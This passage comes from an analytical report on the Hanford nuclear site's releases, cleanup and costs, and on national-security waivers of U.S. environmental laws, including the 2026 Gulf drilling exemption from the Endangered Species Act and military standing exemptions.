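No legal limit on such emissions existed, so the release broke no regulation. In several places, however, it exceeded Hanford's own limits for contamination of plants and animals. Herbert Parker, the site's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". It is not clear that the test achieved much. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence.

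The public learned nothing about the release until 1986, when the government declassified thousands of pages of Hanford records in response to local pressure. It made most of the test report public in 1989, but the Air Force still kept several passages secret. GAO read those passages and found nothing to suggest that the test had been an experiment on people or a trial of radiation as a weapon.

### What Hanford kept from its neighbours

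The Green Run had an intelligence purpose worth hiding from the Soviet Union. Much of Hanford's other secrecy was also meant to avoid alarming people.

In 1946 Hanford sent Karl Herde, a biologist, to farms in the Yakima valley to find out whether radioactive iodine was building up in livestock. Two security agents went with him and introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers that he was testing an instrument for measuring animal health, and held a radiation detector to the animals' throats when the owners weren't looking. He later explained that news of an iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact".

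In 1954, as Hanford expanded, Parker warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the Columbia to public fishing. Officials worried about the publicity, and they worried that outsiders could use river contamination figures to work out how much plutonium the site was making. The second worry was a reasonable ground for withholding the figures, but not the warning. Hanford published neither until many years later. If they had been warned, families who ate fish from the river every week could have reduced their exposure by eating something else.

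ACHRE distinguishes between keeping the purpose of a release secret and hiding that it puts people at risk. The government told the public about many nuclear weapons tests in advance while keeping the bomb designs classified. Hanford could at least have tried something similar.

### The tanks and the groundwater in 2026

Plutonium production ended in the late 1980s. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Hanford overview* reports 56 million gallons of waste still in the 177 tanks, slightly more than GAO's figure. All the tanks are well past their design life, and the state assumes that at least 67 have leaked.

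The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Hanford leaking tanks* lists three tanks that are leaking now: T-111, discovered in 2013; B-109, announced in 2021; and T-101, which the Department of Energy (DOE) declared an "assumed leaker" in August 2024. The leaks are slow. B-109 loses about 560 gallons a year and contains about 13,000 gallons of free liquid, which would take about 23 years to drain at that rate. The rest of its contents are salt and sludge, which will stay in place unless water gets in.

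Workers have been emptying the old tanks and finished the 24th in August 2026, according to the Seattle Daily Journal of Commerce's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval*. But for decades, waste removed from an old tank could go only into a double-shell tank.

That changed in October 2025, when the site's treatment plant began turning tank waste into glass. The process, called vitrification, mixes waste with glass-forming materials, heats the mixture to 2,100 degrees Fahrenheit and pours it into steel containers. The resulting glass is still radioactive, but it cannot leak. By mid-October 2026 the plant had treated just over 250,000 gallons, including 39,000 in September, the local radio station 610 KONA reported in *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant (VIT) Celebrates Treatment Milestone*.

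At September's pace, treating Hanford's 56 million gallons of tank waste would take 120 years, but the glass plant is still in commissioning and should speed up. In November, DOE broke ground on a system to remove most of the radioactivity from liquid waste before it reaches the melters. 610 KONA's *New Hanford Breakthrough Treatment Will Triple Tank Cleanup Speed* gives the expected pretreatment rate as 3.6 million gallons a year, compared with the glass plant's maximum of about 2 million. At the glass plant's maximum rate, treating all 56 million gallons would take 28 years, or longer if workers have to add water to dissolve the salt.

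The plant can currently process only the less radioactive part of the waste. A second building, for roughly 3 million gallons of the most radioactive waste, is under construction. It could cost up to $14 billion, on top of the $18.5 billion that GAO reports for the rest of the project. The country also has no deep repository for the high-level glass that will result.

Groundwater will take the longest to clean up. Schleif (2026), who oversees Hanford for the state, writes that more than 35 billion gallons have been pumped out and treated. The state expects treatment to continue beyond 2100.

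### The Tri-Party Agreement and its deadlines

In 1989 DOE, the EPA and Washington State signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which lists the cleanup work and sets a deadline for each part. The state could finally inspect Hanford, issue permits and sue DOE.

The original plan was to start making glass in 1999 and finish the whole cleanup in about 30 years, but glassmaking started 26 years late. Active cleanup is now expected to end in 2086, assuming Congress provides enough money every year. It has not been doing so, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Hanford's budget at a glance* (2025).

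The parties have changed the deadlines many times. In January 2025 they agreed that DOE would mix some of the less radioactive waste from 22 tanks with grout, a kind of cement, and send it off site instead of vitrifying it. They then pushed back several dates, including DOE's deadline for deciding where to do the grouting, to give the public more time to comment, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Washington State Agencies Finalize Agreement on Future Radioactive Tank Waste Cleanup*. A federal court approved the related changes to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. In a fact sheet that November, DOE (2025) invited comments on further proposed milestones.

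A state official described the usual procedure to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business. When DOE expects to miss a milestone, it tells the regulators, and they try to negotiate a new date. If they cannot agree, the state can still enforce the old one. The deadlines are therefore less binding than they sound, but it is hard to see what else the state could do, because a judge can fine DOE for failing to build a melter but the fine would not get it built.

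Money is the immediate constraint. The state calculated that Hanford needed $6.15 billion in fiscal year 2026 to meet its deadlines. The department's entire cleanup budget for 15 sites was about $8.5 billion in fiscal year 2025.

### What the cleanup will cost

In 2016 the department estimated that finishing the Hanford cleanup would cost $107 billion. By January 2019 the estimate had risen to between $323 billion and $677 billion, with an end date of 2095 (EPA, 2025). *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) gives the latest range as $364 billion to $589.4 billion. The department is 80% confident that the cost will not exceed the upper figure, but that may be too confident, since the estimate at least tripled between 2016 and 2019.

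The department has already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. Adding the remaining cost brings the total to between $429 billion and $654 billion, or $3.1 million to $4.7 million a pound when spread over 70 tons of plutonium. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used about 13.6 pounds, and cleaning up after that much plutonium costs $42 million to $64 million. These figures mix past and future dollars and include some inflation, so the cost in today's money is smaller.

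A good part of the bill depends on how the government chooses to clean up, so the total doesn't measure the damage alone. GAO cites a department estimate that using grout for the remaining low-activity waste could save up to $210 billion. Another department estimate found that filling the emptied tanks with grout and leaving them in the ground, instead of digging them up, could save $18 billion. The state has been wary of grout, partly because it wants the waste in the most durable form available and partly because the department has proposed cheaper plans before. Someone who thinks vitrification is excessive will attribute much of Hanford's cost to current cleanup standards rather than past neglect.

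Whichever method is chosen, the annual cost will be hard to fund. In *Hanford Cleanup Priorities*, a draft for the citizens' board that advises on the site, Sutton, Parsons and colleagues (2026) point out that the department's own baseline requires $5 billion to $12 billion a year for at least three decades, and they doubt the money will be available.

### Did the releases make people ill?

The main danger to neighbours came from radioactive iodine in milk. The iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The thyroid gland needs iodine and absorbs the radioactive kind along with the ordinary kind. A child's thyroid is small, so the same amount of radioactive iodine gives it a larger dose.

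Nobody measured these doses at the time. After the 1986 disclosures, the government paid for the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project. Its researchers used production records to estimate how much iodine left the stacks, weather records to estimate where it landed, and data on farming and diet to estimate how much each person swallowed. Errors at each step carry over into the next, and the estimate for any one person depends heavily on what someone remembers about the milk that person drank as a toddler forty years earlier. GAO noted that by 1993 preliminary results suggested some infants downwind had received doses above modern limits between 1945 and 1947.

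Congress also ordered a study of whether the iodine had caused disease. Scott Davis, Kenneth Kopecky and colleagues identified 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington for the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, published in *JAMA* in 2004. They were able to examine and estimate doses for 3,440 of them. Doctors checked each person's thyroid by hand and with ultrasound, and took a biopsy where they found a suspicious lump.

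The researchers found no relationship between the dose people received from Hanford's iodine and thyroid cancer, benign nodules, underactive thyroids or any of the other conditions they looked for. If the iodine had caused thyroid disease, people with higher doses should have had more of it. The average dose was 174 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation), and half the participants had received less than 97.

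The Hanford study was careful, and its result surprised many people who lived nearby. But iodine-131 can cause thyroid cancer in children. Studies after the Chernobyl accident found a clear increase in groups whose average doses were several times higher than those at Hanford. So the Hanford result means either that the effect at lower doses is very small or that the study could not detect it.

Critics argued for the second explanation. A National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed an early draft praised the design but thought the researchers had overstated how much a negative finding could prove. Owen Hoffman and colleagues argued in 2007 that the doses were too uncertain for the study to be conclusive. If researchers assign many people the wrong dose, a real trend looks flatter than it is.

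Thyroid cancer is also so rare that a small increase is hard to detect. If 16 people in a group this size would have developed it anyway, and Hanford's iodine caused four more cases, the increase would be very hard to distinguish from chance, which commonly moves a count of 16 up or down by four. Comparing people by dose helps a little, provided that the doses are right. The study is good evidence against a large epidemic of thyroid disease, but much weaker evidence against a handful of extra cancers.

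It also covered only the thyroid. Its results cannot settle whether fish from the river or work inside the plants harmed anyone.

### Mayak

The Soviet Union's own plutonium plant, Mayak, began operating in the southern Urals in 1948. Like Hanford, it was secret, rushed and free of outside regulators, but the results were much worse.

Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak discharged nearly 3 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Hanford stored its most concentrated waste in tanks from the beginning, and the river beside it was much larger. The total curies released at each site are a poor guide to harm, because Hanford's airborne iodine decayed in weeks, while the Techa received strontium and caesium with half-lives of about 30 years. Researchers who followed roughly 30,000 people from villages along the Techa found that rates of leukaemia and other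 cancers rose with radiation dose.

In September 1957, one of Mayak's waste tanks exploded after its cooling failed. The blast contaminated thousands of square miles, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. They did not officially admit to the accident until 1989.

Hanford and Mayak both operated without outside regulation, but their outcomes were very different. Hanford had a radiation safety staff from the start, with the authority to decide when the plant could process fuel, and they used it. We can't tell from this comparison how either site would have fared with an independent inspector, since neither had one.

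### How much the lack of regulation explains

The dates weaken the claim that exemption from the law caused Hanford's contamination. Hanford finished its last single-shell tank in 1964, and Congress did not pass the modern water and hazardous waste laws until the 1970s. For most of the production years, a private chemical plant would also have faced few federal limits on what it put into the ground. The country had no independent nuclear regulator before 1975, even for private plants.

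The war explains some of the rest. Hanford built 64 of its single-shell tanks in 1943 and 1944, including all three that are now leaking. The engineers who built them were working quickly in the middle of a world war. Their successors are easier to blame, because they built another 85 tanks to the same basic design in peacetime and left waste in the old ones for decades.

Part of the iodine releases can reasonably be excused by ignorance, since nobody at Hanford knew in 1949 that milk was the main route by which iodine entered the body. Healy later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly to the Green Run if he had known this. But Parker did know about the contamination of fish, so ignorance does not excuse it.

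By the crude measure of remaining cleanup cost per tonne of fuel processed, a licensed civilian plant did no better than Hanford. A private company ran the plant at West Valley, New York, between 1966 and 1972, separating plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. GAO reports that finishing the cleanup there could cost another $1.4 billion to $10.6 billion, depending on whether the government digs up the waste. The plant processed about 640 tonnes of fuel, so the remaining cost is between $2 million and $17 million a tonne. Hanford processed roughly 100,000 tonnes, and its remaining cost is about $4 million to $6 million a tonne.

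The comparison is somewhat unfair to licensing. Small plants cost more to clean up per tonne, and some of West Valley's fuel had spent longer in a reactor and contained more fission products. More importantly, the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the licence, was also promoting the industry at the time. When the company wanted to reopen the plant in the 1970s, it decided that the upgrades needed to meet stricter rules would cost too much, and it left. Regulation did not keep West Valley clean, but it helped to end reprocessing there after six years, while Hanford's separation plants ran, with interruptions, for more than forty.

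The uranium mill at Moab, Utah, is a similar case. It was a commercial business that piled up 16 million tons of waste on unlined ground beside the Colorado River. It sold to the commission and later to power companies, but its waste handling did not improve when it sold to civilians.

The exemption can explain mainly what happened after the early 1970s, when other industries came under outside control and Hanford did not. Hanford discharged untreated liquid into the soil until 1995, when it stopped because the 1989 Tri-Party Agreement required it to. Workers finished pumping the removable liquid out of the single-shell tanks in the following decade, after the state had threatened to sue. Both measures had been well within the department's technical ability for years.

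The Green Run belongs on this list too. It took place in peacetime, the operators knew they were turning off safety equipment, and they would at least have had to give an outside regulator their reasons. Yet it accounted for only about 1% of the iodine that Hanford released in the 1940s. Ordinary production released the rest, most of it before the commission existed.

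## Waivers granted case by case by the president or a cabinet officer

Congress put a waiver clause in almost every environmental law that it applied to the government. Even after it brought federal sites under the pollution laws in the 1970s, a president could have signed waivers excusing Hanford from most of them for a year at a time. Presidents rarely used these clauses for decades, but since April 2025 the government has used two of them to exempt more than 150 commercial plants and all oil and gas drilling in federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico.

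### What the clauses allow

The waiver clauses for air, water, waste and noise are nearly identical because Congress modelled the later ones on the Clean Air Act's, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2002. Superfund, the law on cleaning up old contaminated sites, has a narrower clause that covers only the Defense and Energy departments.

| Law | Who decides | Test | Longest period | Report to Congress |
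|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, federal sources | President | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January until 2000 |
| Clean Air Act, toxic pollutants | President | Technology unavailable, and national security | Two years, renewable | For each exemption |
| Clean Water Act | President | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | President | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January |
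| Solid and hazardous waste law | President | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January until 2000 |
| Noise Control Act | President | "Paramount interest" | One year, renewable | Each January, as enacted |
| Coastal Zone Management Act | President, after an agency loses in court | "Paramount interest" | None stated | None |
| Superfund | President | National security | One year, renewable | Within 30 days |
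| Endangered Species Act | Secretary of Defense, through a committee | National security | None stated | None |

The Congressional Research Service found that none of these laws defines its test for a waiver, so in practice a waiver depends on whether the president or the defence secretary says that an activity meets the test.

The firmer limits are on how long a waiver can last and what it can cover. The U.S. Code's *Federal facilities pollution control*, for instance, bars the president from exempting a federal site from the standards for toxic discharges or for new sources of water pollution, however strong the military reason.

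Annual reports were supposed to let Congress monitor these waivers. The text of the Clean Air Act still requires one, but a note in the U.S. Code shows that the duty ended in May 2000, under a law that abolished many routine reports. The Code has the same note for solid waste but none for drinking water, where Congress rewrote the clause in 1996. Anyone counting waivers since 2000 therefore has fewer official lists to check.

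Under Executive Order 12088 of 1978, the head of an agency that wants a pollution waiver normally recommends it to the president through the White House budget office, and the EPA's administrator also advises the president. The Endangered Species Act does not provide for such advice from the regulator when the defence secretary invokes national security.

### Fort Allen and decades of little use

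Jimmy Carter used the pollution waivers in October 1980 for Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico. Large numbers of Cubans and Haitians had reached Florida by boat that year, and the government wanted to house some of them at the base. Puerto Rico objected, partly on environmental grounds. Carter exempted the base from federal pollution laws for a year in Executive Order 12244, declaring the exemption to be in the paramount interest of the United States. Ronald Reagan renewed it in 1981.

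In some ways this was a model waiver, because it named one site, gave a reason and had an expiry date. But housing refugees is not a military activity, even on a military base, so "paramount interest" already covered much more than defence.

The few later exemptions included repeated ones from 1995 onward for the secret air base at Groom Lake, Nevada, and one that George W. Bush granted for navy sonar in 2008. Nobody used the national-security clause of the Endangered Species Act until 2026.

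Waivers may be few because the laws seldom got in the way of anything the armed forces badly needed, or because the armed forces had easier ways to avoid them, such as exclusions. Both explanations are probably true, so the small number of waivers is only weak evidence that the military could operate under the laws.

### The defence secretary's finding on Gulf oil

The Endangered Species Act forbids people to harm listed animals without authorisation. It also forbids federal agencies to carry out or permit anything likely to jeopardise a listed species' survival.

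Before the Interior Department approves drilling in the Gulf, it must consult the government's wildlife agencies. They predict the effect on each species in a biological opinion and set conditions for accidental harm. A company that keeps to the conditions is not liable if one of its ships hits a turtle. A single opinion from the National Marine Fisheries Service covers the whole federal drilling programme in the Gulf, so a court that cancels that opinion removes this protection from everyone at once.

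That nearly happened in 2024. A federal court in Maryland cancelled the service's 2020 opinion, finding that it underestimated the risk of oil spills and relied on whale numbers from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). But the court delayed the effect of its order until May 2025, the service finished a new opinion that month, and drilling never stopped. Opponents sued over the new opinion within hours, with environmental groups considering it too weak and Louisiana considering it too strict. In January 2026 a court in Louisiana partly agreed with the state but left the opinion in force.

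On 13 March 2026, during a war with Iran that had disrupted oil shipping, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for an exemption for all oil and gas activity in the Gulf programme. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued the finding in 103 numbered paragraphs. The Gulf produces 15% of American crude oil, about two million barrels a day, and seven refineries there supply fuel to 85 military bases. Government analysts estimated that losing this oil would raise the price of jet fuel by 28–37% in 2027. Russia and Iran would also earn more from their exports.

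The finding is weakest in linking the lawsuits to a loss of two million barrels a day, which would clearly be harmful. Hegseth did not estimate how likely a court was to halt drilling. He wrote that he had to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes" (vacatur is a court's cancellation of an agency's decision).

Waiting would probably have done little harm. The court in 2024 gave the government about nine months to avoid a shutdown, and Hegseth got his exemption in 18 days. If a court had cancelled the 2025 opinion on similar terms, he could have made his finding then and still had more than eight months to spare. Another judge might have allowed less time. That risk was a reason to prepare the paperwork, but it hardly required exempting the whole Gulf in advance.

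Hegseth also argued that lawsuits damage security even if drilling continues, because they discourage companies from investing and take up the time of officials who issue permits. The Department of War treats each of these harms as enough on its own to justify the exemption. By that reasoning, almost any industry that matters to the economy could qualify once someone sued under the Act.

Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* claims that officials had never denied a permit or rejected a development plan in the Gulf because of the law. Earthjustice has an interest in saying this because it represents groups suing over the exemption, but Hegseth did not name any permit that the law had blocked in his finding.

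The finding contains an arithmetic error. It lists an extra 125,000 barrels a day that Canada and Mexico could supply and 625,000 from the national oil reserve, but gives the total as 625,000, less than a third of the loss. The correct total is 750,000, or 37.5% of the loss. That would still leave most of the loss uncovered, but a reviewer would normally catch such an error, and the law did not assign anyone to review the finding.

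### Why the committee could not refuse

The request went to the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of six senior federal officials that ordinarily also includes someone from each affected state. People call it the God Squad because it can allow a project that may wipe out a species.

An ordinary applicant has to show that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a region or the nation. If the committee agrees, the applicant must also take steps to limit the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) counts only two exemptions granted this way, in 1979 and 1992.

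None of those tests applied to Hegseth. Under section 7(j) of the Act, "notwithstanding any other provision," the committee "shall grant an exemption" if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. "Shall" leaves the committee no choice, and "notwithstanding" sets aside the criteria it would otherwise apply. The committee adopted this reading in its order (*Endangered Species Committee*, Federal Register, 2026). All six members, including Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who works for Hegseth, voted yes on 31 March.

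The committee's reading seems right on the main point, although the Congressional Research Service thinks the Act leaves it unclear whether the usual procedure must still be followed when the secretary makes a security finding. If the committee is right, the secretary need consider only security, and the panel that Congress created to weigh the species against the security interest is not allowed to do so.

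The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. The fisheries service assumed that a lease could last 40 years, so some of the activity could continue until about 2069. By contrast, the president can exempt a boiler at a naval base from air-pollution rules for only a year at a time, even if he considers it vital to the country's survival.

### The argument about Rice's whale

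Rice's whale is the only baleen whale (the kind that filters its food from seawater) that lives in the Gulf all year. The fisheries service estimated in 2022 that 51 were left, so each death removes about 2% of the species. Collisions with ships are a serious danger, and the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 probably killed some of the whales.

Hegseth wrote that the exemption "will not materially increase the risk to protected species", because the drilling programme already includes protective measures. The committee's order requires companies to continue these measures.

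The dispute is over which measures still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, they are the ones that the drilling regulators had adopted before they consulted the wildlife agencies. The fisheries service took these measures into account in its assessment and still concluded that drilling could jeopardise the whale without further precautions, including some against ship strikes. The exemption seems to remove the duty to take those further precautions. If so, Hegseth's reassurance is hard to reconcile with the service's conclusion.

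The whale still has some legal protection under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, and companies were still following the extra precautions in early May 2026. Earthjustice's *Gulf environmental groups sue Trump administration over decision to exempt* says that the exemption could affect at least 20 listed species, and that every earlier case before the committee had concerned a single project and a single species.

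### The court rulings through November 2026

By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on whether Hegseth's finding was justified. The outcomes had depended on timing and on which court should hear the cases.

On 27 March Judge Rudolph Contreras, in Washington, refused to stop the committee from meeting. Government lawyers had argued that the committee had not yet made the decision being challenged, according to WTOP News' *Judge won't block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling from Endangered Species* (2026). *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed the Maryland lawsuit over the 2025 biological opinion in June. The exemption had made that case moot because drillers no longer needed a biological opinion.

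Environmental groups had also challenged the exemption itself in the federal district court in Washington. The court dismissed all three cases between 16 and 23 November, ruling that Congress had sent every challenge to such exemptions directly to the courts of appeals, as RTTNews (2026) reported. The first dismissal also covered the claims against Hegseth's finding. The plaintiffs had argued in their complaint, which Earthjustice published, that he had shown no irreconcilable conflict between protecting species and producing oil. They have 60 days to appeal.

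The groups had also filed and then withdrawn petitions in the appeals courts. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the only challengers left there are oil and gas interests, which object to the exemption's conditions. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, will hear argument on 6 January 2027 about whether the committee can require protective measures when it grants an exemption. If the oil companies win, they may no longer have to carry out the measures that Hegseth cited as protection for the whale.

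### Commercial plants and toxic air pollution

Most of the pollution waivers cover only federally owned facilities, but Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, the clause for toxic air pollutants, covers "any stationary source", including a privately owned factory. To grant an exemption under it, the president must determine both that the technology to meet a standard is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interest.

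No president had used the clause before April 2025, when Donald Trump exempted about 70 coal-fired power stations from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals. The EPA had invited companies to apply by email in March. Later that year Trump also exempted chemical works, plants that sterilise medical equipment, iron-ore processors, coke ovens and a copper smelter. By the end of 2025 he had exempted more than 150 plants, each for two years.

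The technology requirement should limit these waivers, because whether a filter exists is a factual question. When the EPA tightened the coal rule in 2024, it estimated that the large majority of coal plants already met the new limit on particles that carry toxic metals. But Trump said in his coal proclamation that the necessary technology did not exist in a "commercially viable" form.

Trump's reading turns an engineering question into a question about money. It also makes it easier for a private coal plant to cite cost than for an army base, because a federal site can cite lack of funds only after Congress has refused the money.

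The security requirement is easier to defend, because a country at war needs electricity, steel and sterile surgical equipment. But it also needs many other products, so without the technology requirement the clause would exempt much of heavy industry.

Environmental and community groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025, and later over those for chemical plants and sterilisers. They argue that the controls exist and that other plants already use them. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" whose decisions judges can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. To win, the groups probably have to show that Trump exceeded the powers Congress gave him, which is harder than showing that he got the facts wrong.

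### The proposed exemption from environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study and publish the likely effects of major projects before going ahead. It has no presidential waiver clause, and courts have refused to read a general defence exemption into it. The Congressional Research Service cites as an example a 1977 appeals court decision on the Navy's Trident submarine programme.

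In July 2025 the Pentagon proposed that Congress add a presidential exemption to the Act. This would make the Act more like the pollution laws, but the Act only requires the military to find out what effects its projects will have and tell the public. It does not limit what the military can build, so an exemption could save time and money but could not make a weapon perform better.

Agencies can already withhold classified impact statements, so secrecy is also a weak reason for the change. Speed is a better reason, because in 2025 the White House withdrew federal regulations that had for decades let agencies make alternative arrangements in an emergency. But Congress could write an emergency procedure into the Act without letting the president cancel reviews of routine construction.

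### From military bases to civilian industry

The government extended national-security waivers from military bases to private industry by using existing laws in a way earlier administrations had not. The toxic-air clause already covered any plant, and the endangered-species clause covered any "agency action", which includes giving a company permission to drill.

There is a reasonable argument for exempting civilian suppliers, because armed forces depend on them. A waiver for an air base would be useless if the base's only source of jet fuel had to close. This argument supports exempting a particular supplier that the military cannot replace, but the Gulf finding covers every well in the programme. The finding gives the number of bases that Gulf refineries supply, but not how much of the Gulf's oil the military uses.

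The argument also has no clear limit. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of similar exemptions for oil drilling in other regions, water supply and fishing, and suggests that Congress could define "national security". In all of these cases, as in the Gulf and at the coal plants, the rules mainly impose compliance costs on civilian businesses, and nobody claims that the rules make weapons worse.

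Judges were much more sceptical when the government cited national security to stop energy projects. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended construction of five wind farms off the East Coast, citing classified Pentagon assessments and the risk that turbines would interfere with radar. The developers sued, and by early February 2026 federal judges had allowed work on all five to resume while the cases continued. One problem with the government's case was that the order stopped construction, while the radar interference would come mainly from operating turbines.

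The oil and wind cases involved different legal questions and different kinds of harm, so their outcomes do not show that judges believed the government more about oil than about wind. The wind developers could rely on the ordinary rule that an agency must give adequate reasons for halting a project it has approved, so the judges had to examine the government's security claim. The judges in the Gulf cases never reached the security claim. The wind developers could also easily prove that they were losing large sums every day, whereas the Gulf plaintiffs were trying to prevent future harm to whales.

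## Standing exemptions for military equipment and training, and their effect on readiness

A standing exemption written by Congress or a regulator covers every tank, shell or exercise that fits its description. Unlike most waivers, it doesn't require anyone to sign a finding, renew it or report to Congress how often the armed forces relied on it. This is convenient for a military that does much the same things every week, but it also means nobody has to check whether the exemption is still necessary.

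### Combat equipment

The simplest equipment exemptions work through definitions. The Noise Control Act of 1972 lets the EPA set noise limits for new products, but its definition of a product excludes weapons and equipment designed for combat. The federal motor vehicle safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and seat belts, do not apply to vehicles built to military specifications and sold directly to the armed forces. The Army must therefore write any brake requirements for these vehicles into the contract.

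Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the provisions for exempting engines/equipment for national security* (2012), a defence agency's engine was "exempt without a request" from emission standards if the equipment it was installed in had "armor, permanently attached weaponry, or other substantial features typical of military combat". Manufacturers of other military engines, such as those for ordinary forklifts, had to request an exemption, explain why they needed it and get a defence agency to endorse the request.

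In a letter to manufacturers, EPA (2020) explained that to use the automatic exemption, they need a written request from the agency that wants the engine and must attach a permanent label to the engine. But the rule does not require anyone to count the requests or show that a cleaner engine would have performed worse.

The list of automatic exemptions has grown. The version in force in January 2025 also covers gas turbines on ships, diesel engines on vessels with special stealth or manoeuvring requirements, and some equipment for use abroad. Part of this growth may be consolidation of existing rules, since eCFR's *National security exemption*, the rule for marine engines, now just refers to the general rule.

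The exemption for equipment used abroad has the clearest military justification. Some exhaust-cleaning technology works only with very low-sulphur fuel, which is unavailable in parts of the world. A generator that depends on this technology could fail where the Army has to fight, so applying the emission standard would reduce the Army's capability. eCFR's *Exemptions for national security and military use* also exempts the fuel for exempt tactical vehicles from civilian fuel standards. The exemption for ships' gas turbines is harder to justify on military grounds because it applies even if a cleaner turbine would work just as well.

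### What the Pentagon asked for in 2002

Training had fewer standing exemptions than equipment, and the Pentagon wanted more so that it would not have to request waivers. GAO's *Military Training* (2008) reports that the Pentagon had received every waiver it requested.

In 2002 the Department of Defense sent Congress a package called the Readiness and Range Preservation Initiative. Two of its eight provisions concerned land deals for conservation, and Congress passed both. With each of the other six, the department sought relief from a different environmental law.

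| Law | What the Pentagon wanted | Result by 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Permission to kill birds unintentionally during training | Enacted in the fiscal 2003 defence act |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Power to exempt defence activities, and a narrower definition of "harassment" | Enacted in the fiscal 2004 defence act |
| Endangered Species Act | No "critical habitat" on bases with an approved wildlife plan | Enacted in the fiscal 2004 defence act |
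| Clean Air Act | Up to three years to fit training emissions into state air plans | Refused |
| Solid and hazardous waste law | Munitions on working ranges not to count as "solid waste" | Refused |
| Superfund | Munitions on working ranges not to count as a "release" of hazardous substances | Refused |

The bird provision is a true standing exemption. The armed forces must agree conservation measures with the wildlife service if they judge that an exercise may seriously harm a bird population, and the Interior Secretary can withdraw permission for a particular activity. By 2008 neither the Pentagon nor the wildlife service could name an exercise that anyone had judged harmful enough to trigger this duty. This may be partly because the regulations were only a year old and partly because the armed forces make the first judgement themselves.

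The marine mammal provision mostly lets the Defense Secretary exempt activities for up to two years at a time. The Secretary must first confer with the responsible cabinet secretary, and must notify the armed services committees within 30 days. Only the changes to the ordinary rules, including the new definition of harassment, are permanent.

Critical habitat is land that the government designates as important to a species' survival, and federal agencies must consult the wildlife service before doing anything likely to damage it. Under the 2003 amendment, a base can avoid designation if the Interior Secretary finds in writing that the base's wildlife plan benefits the species. Wildlife officials told GAO that they had generally been leaving out bases with such plans already. The base must still obey the rest of the Endangered Species Act. The Pentagon objected to calling such provisions "exemptions"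 and called them clarifications, which seems fair in this case.

GAO found no instance in which the bird or habitat provisions had harmed wildlife. Some protected species were doing well on military land. On San Clemente Island, off California, a captive breeding programme helped raise the number of loggerhead shrikes, an endangered bird, from about 18 in 2000 to more than 88 in 2007. Environmental groups worried that base commanders would write weak plans, but could not identify a population that had declined as a result.

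Congress seems to have been more willing to act where a court had already interfered with training. In March 2002 a federal judge ruled that the Navy was violating the Migratory Bird Treaty Act by bombing Farallon de Medinilla, a small Pacific island it used as a target. Environmental groups had also challenged the Navy's low-frequency sonar before Congress changed the Marine Mammal Protection Act (Bearden, 2008, *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense*).

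The Pentagon had no comparable cases for the three requests that Congress refused. It could not name an occasion when the Clean Air Act had stopped it from moving troops or equipment to an area with polluted air. When it asked the armed services before the 2005 round of base closures whether this would be a problem, they said it would not. The refused exemptions would also have posed a more direct risk to people, who might have breathed the polluted air or drunk contaminated water. The Pentagon repeated the requests every year through fiscal 2008 and dropped them from its 2009 proposal.

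### The munitions rule

Waste law applies to things that people have discarded, and the waste and Superfund requests grew out of a dispute over whether that includes fired shells. If it does, a gunnery range is a waste dump, and the Army might have to clean it up after each exercise.

The EPA tried to settle when fired munitions become waste with its Military Munitions Rule of 1997, under which a fired shell is not subject to waste law until someone moves it. The EPA reasoned that a soldier who fires a shell on a range is using it for its intended purpose, not throwing it away.

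The 1997 rule gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted, but a court could strike it down if it conflicted with the waste law it was based on. The Pentagon worried that a private lawsuit would lead to such a ruling and close a range, so it asked Congress to write the rule into the law itself. It also asked for a matching change to Superfund, which the rule did not cover.

Critics thought these changes would do more than confirm the existing rule. According to Bearden, they feared that states would lose the authority to check whether contamination was spreading from a range, and that citizens could no longer sue to force a cleanup. Chemicals from munitions can reach groundwater, which can carry them off the range. EPA officials said they had never ordered the cleanup of a working range unless contamination was leaving it. The agency warned the White House budget office that under the Pentagon's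 proposal, state regulators might have to wait until people or wildlife outside the range had been harmed, by which time a cleanup could cost more.

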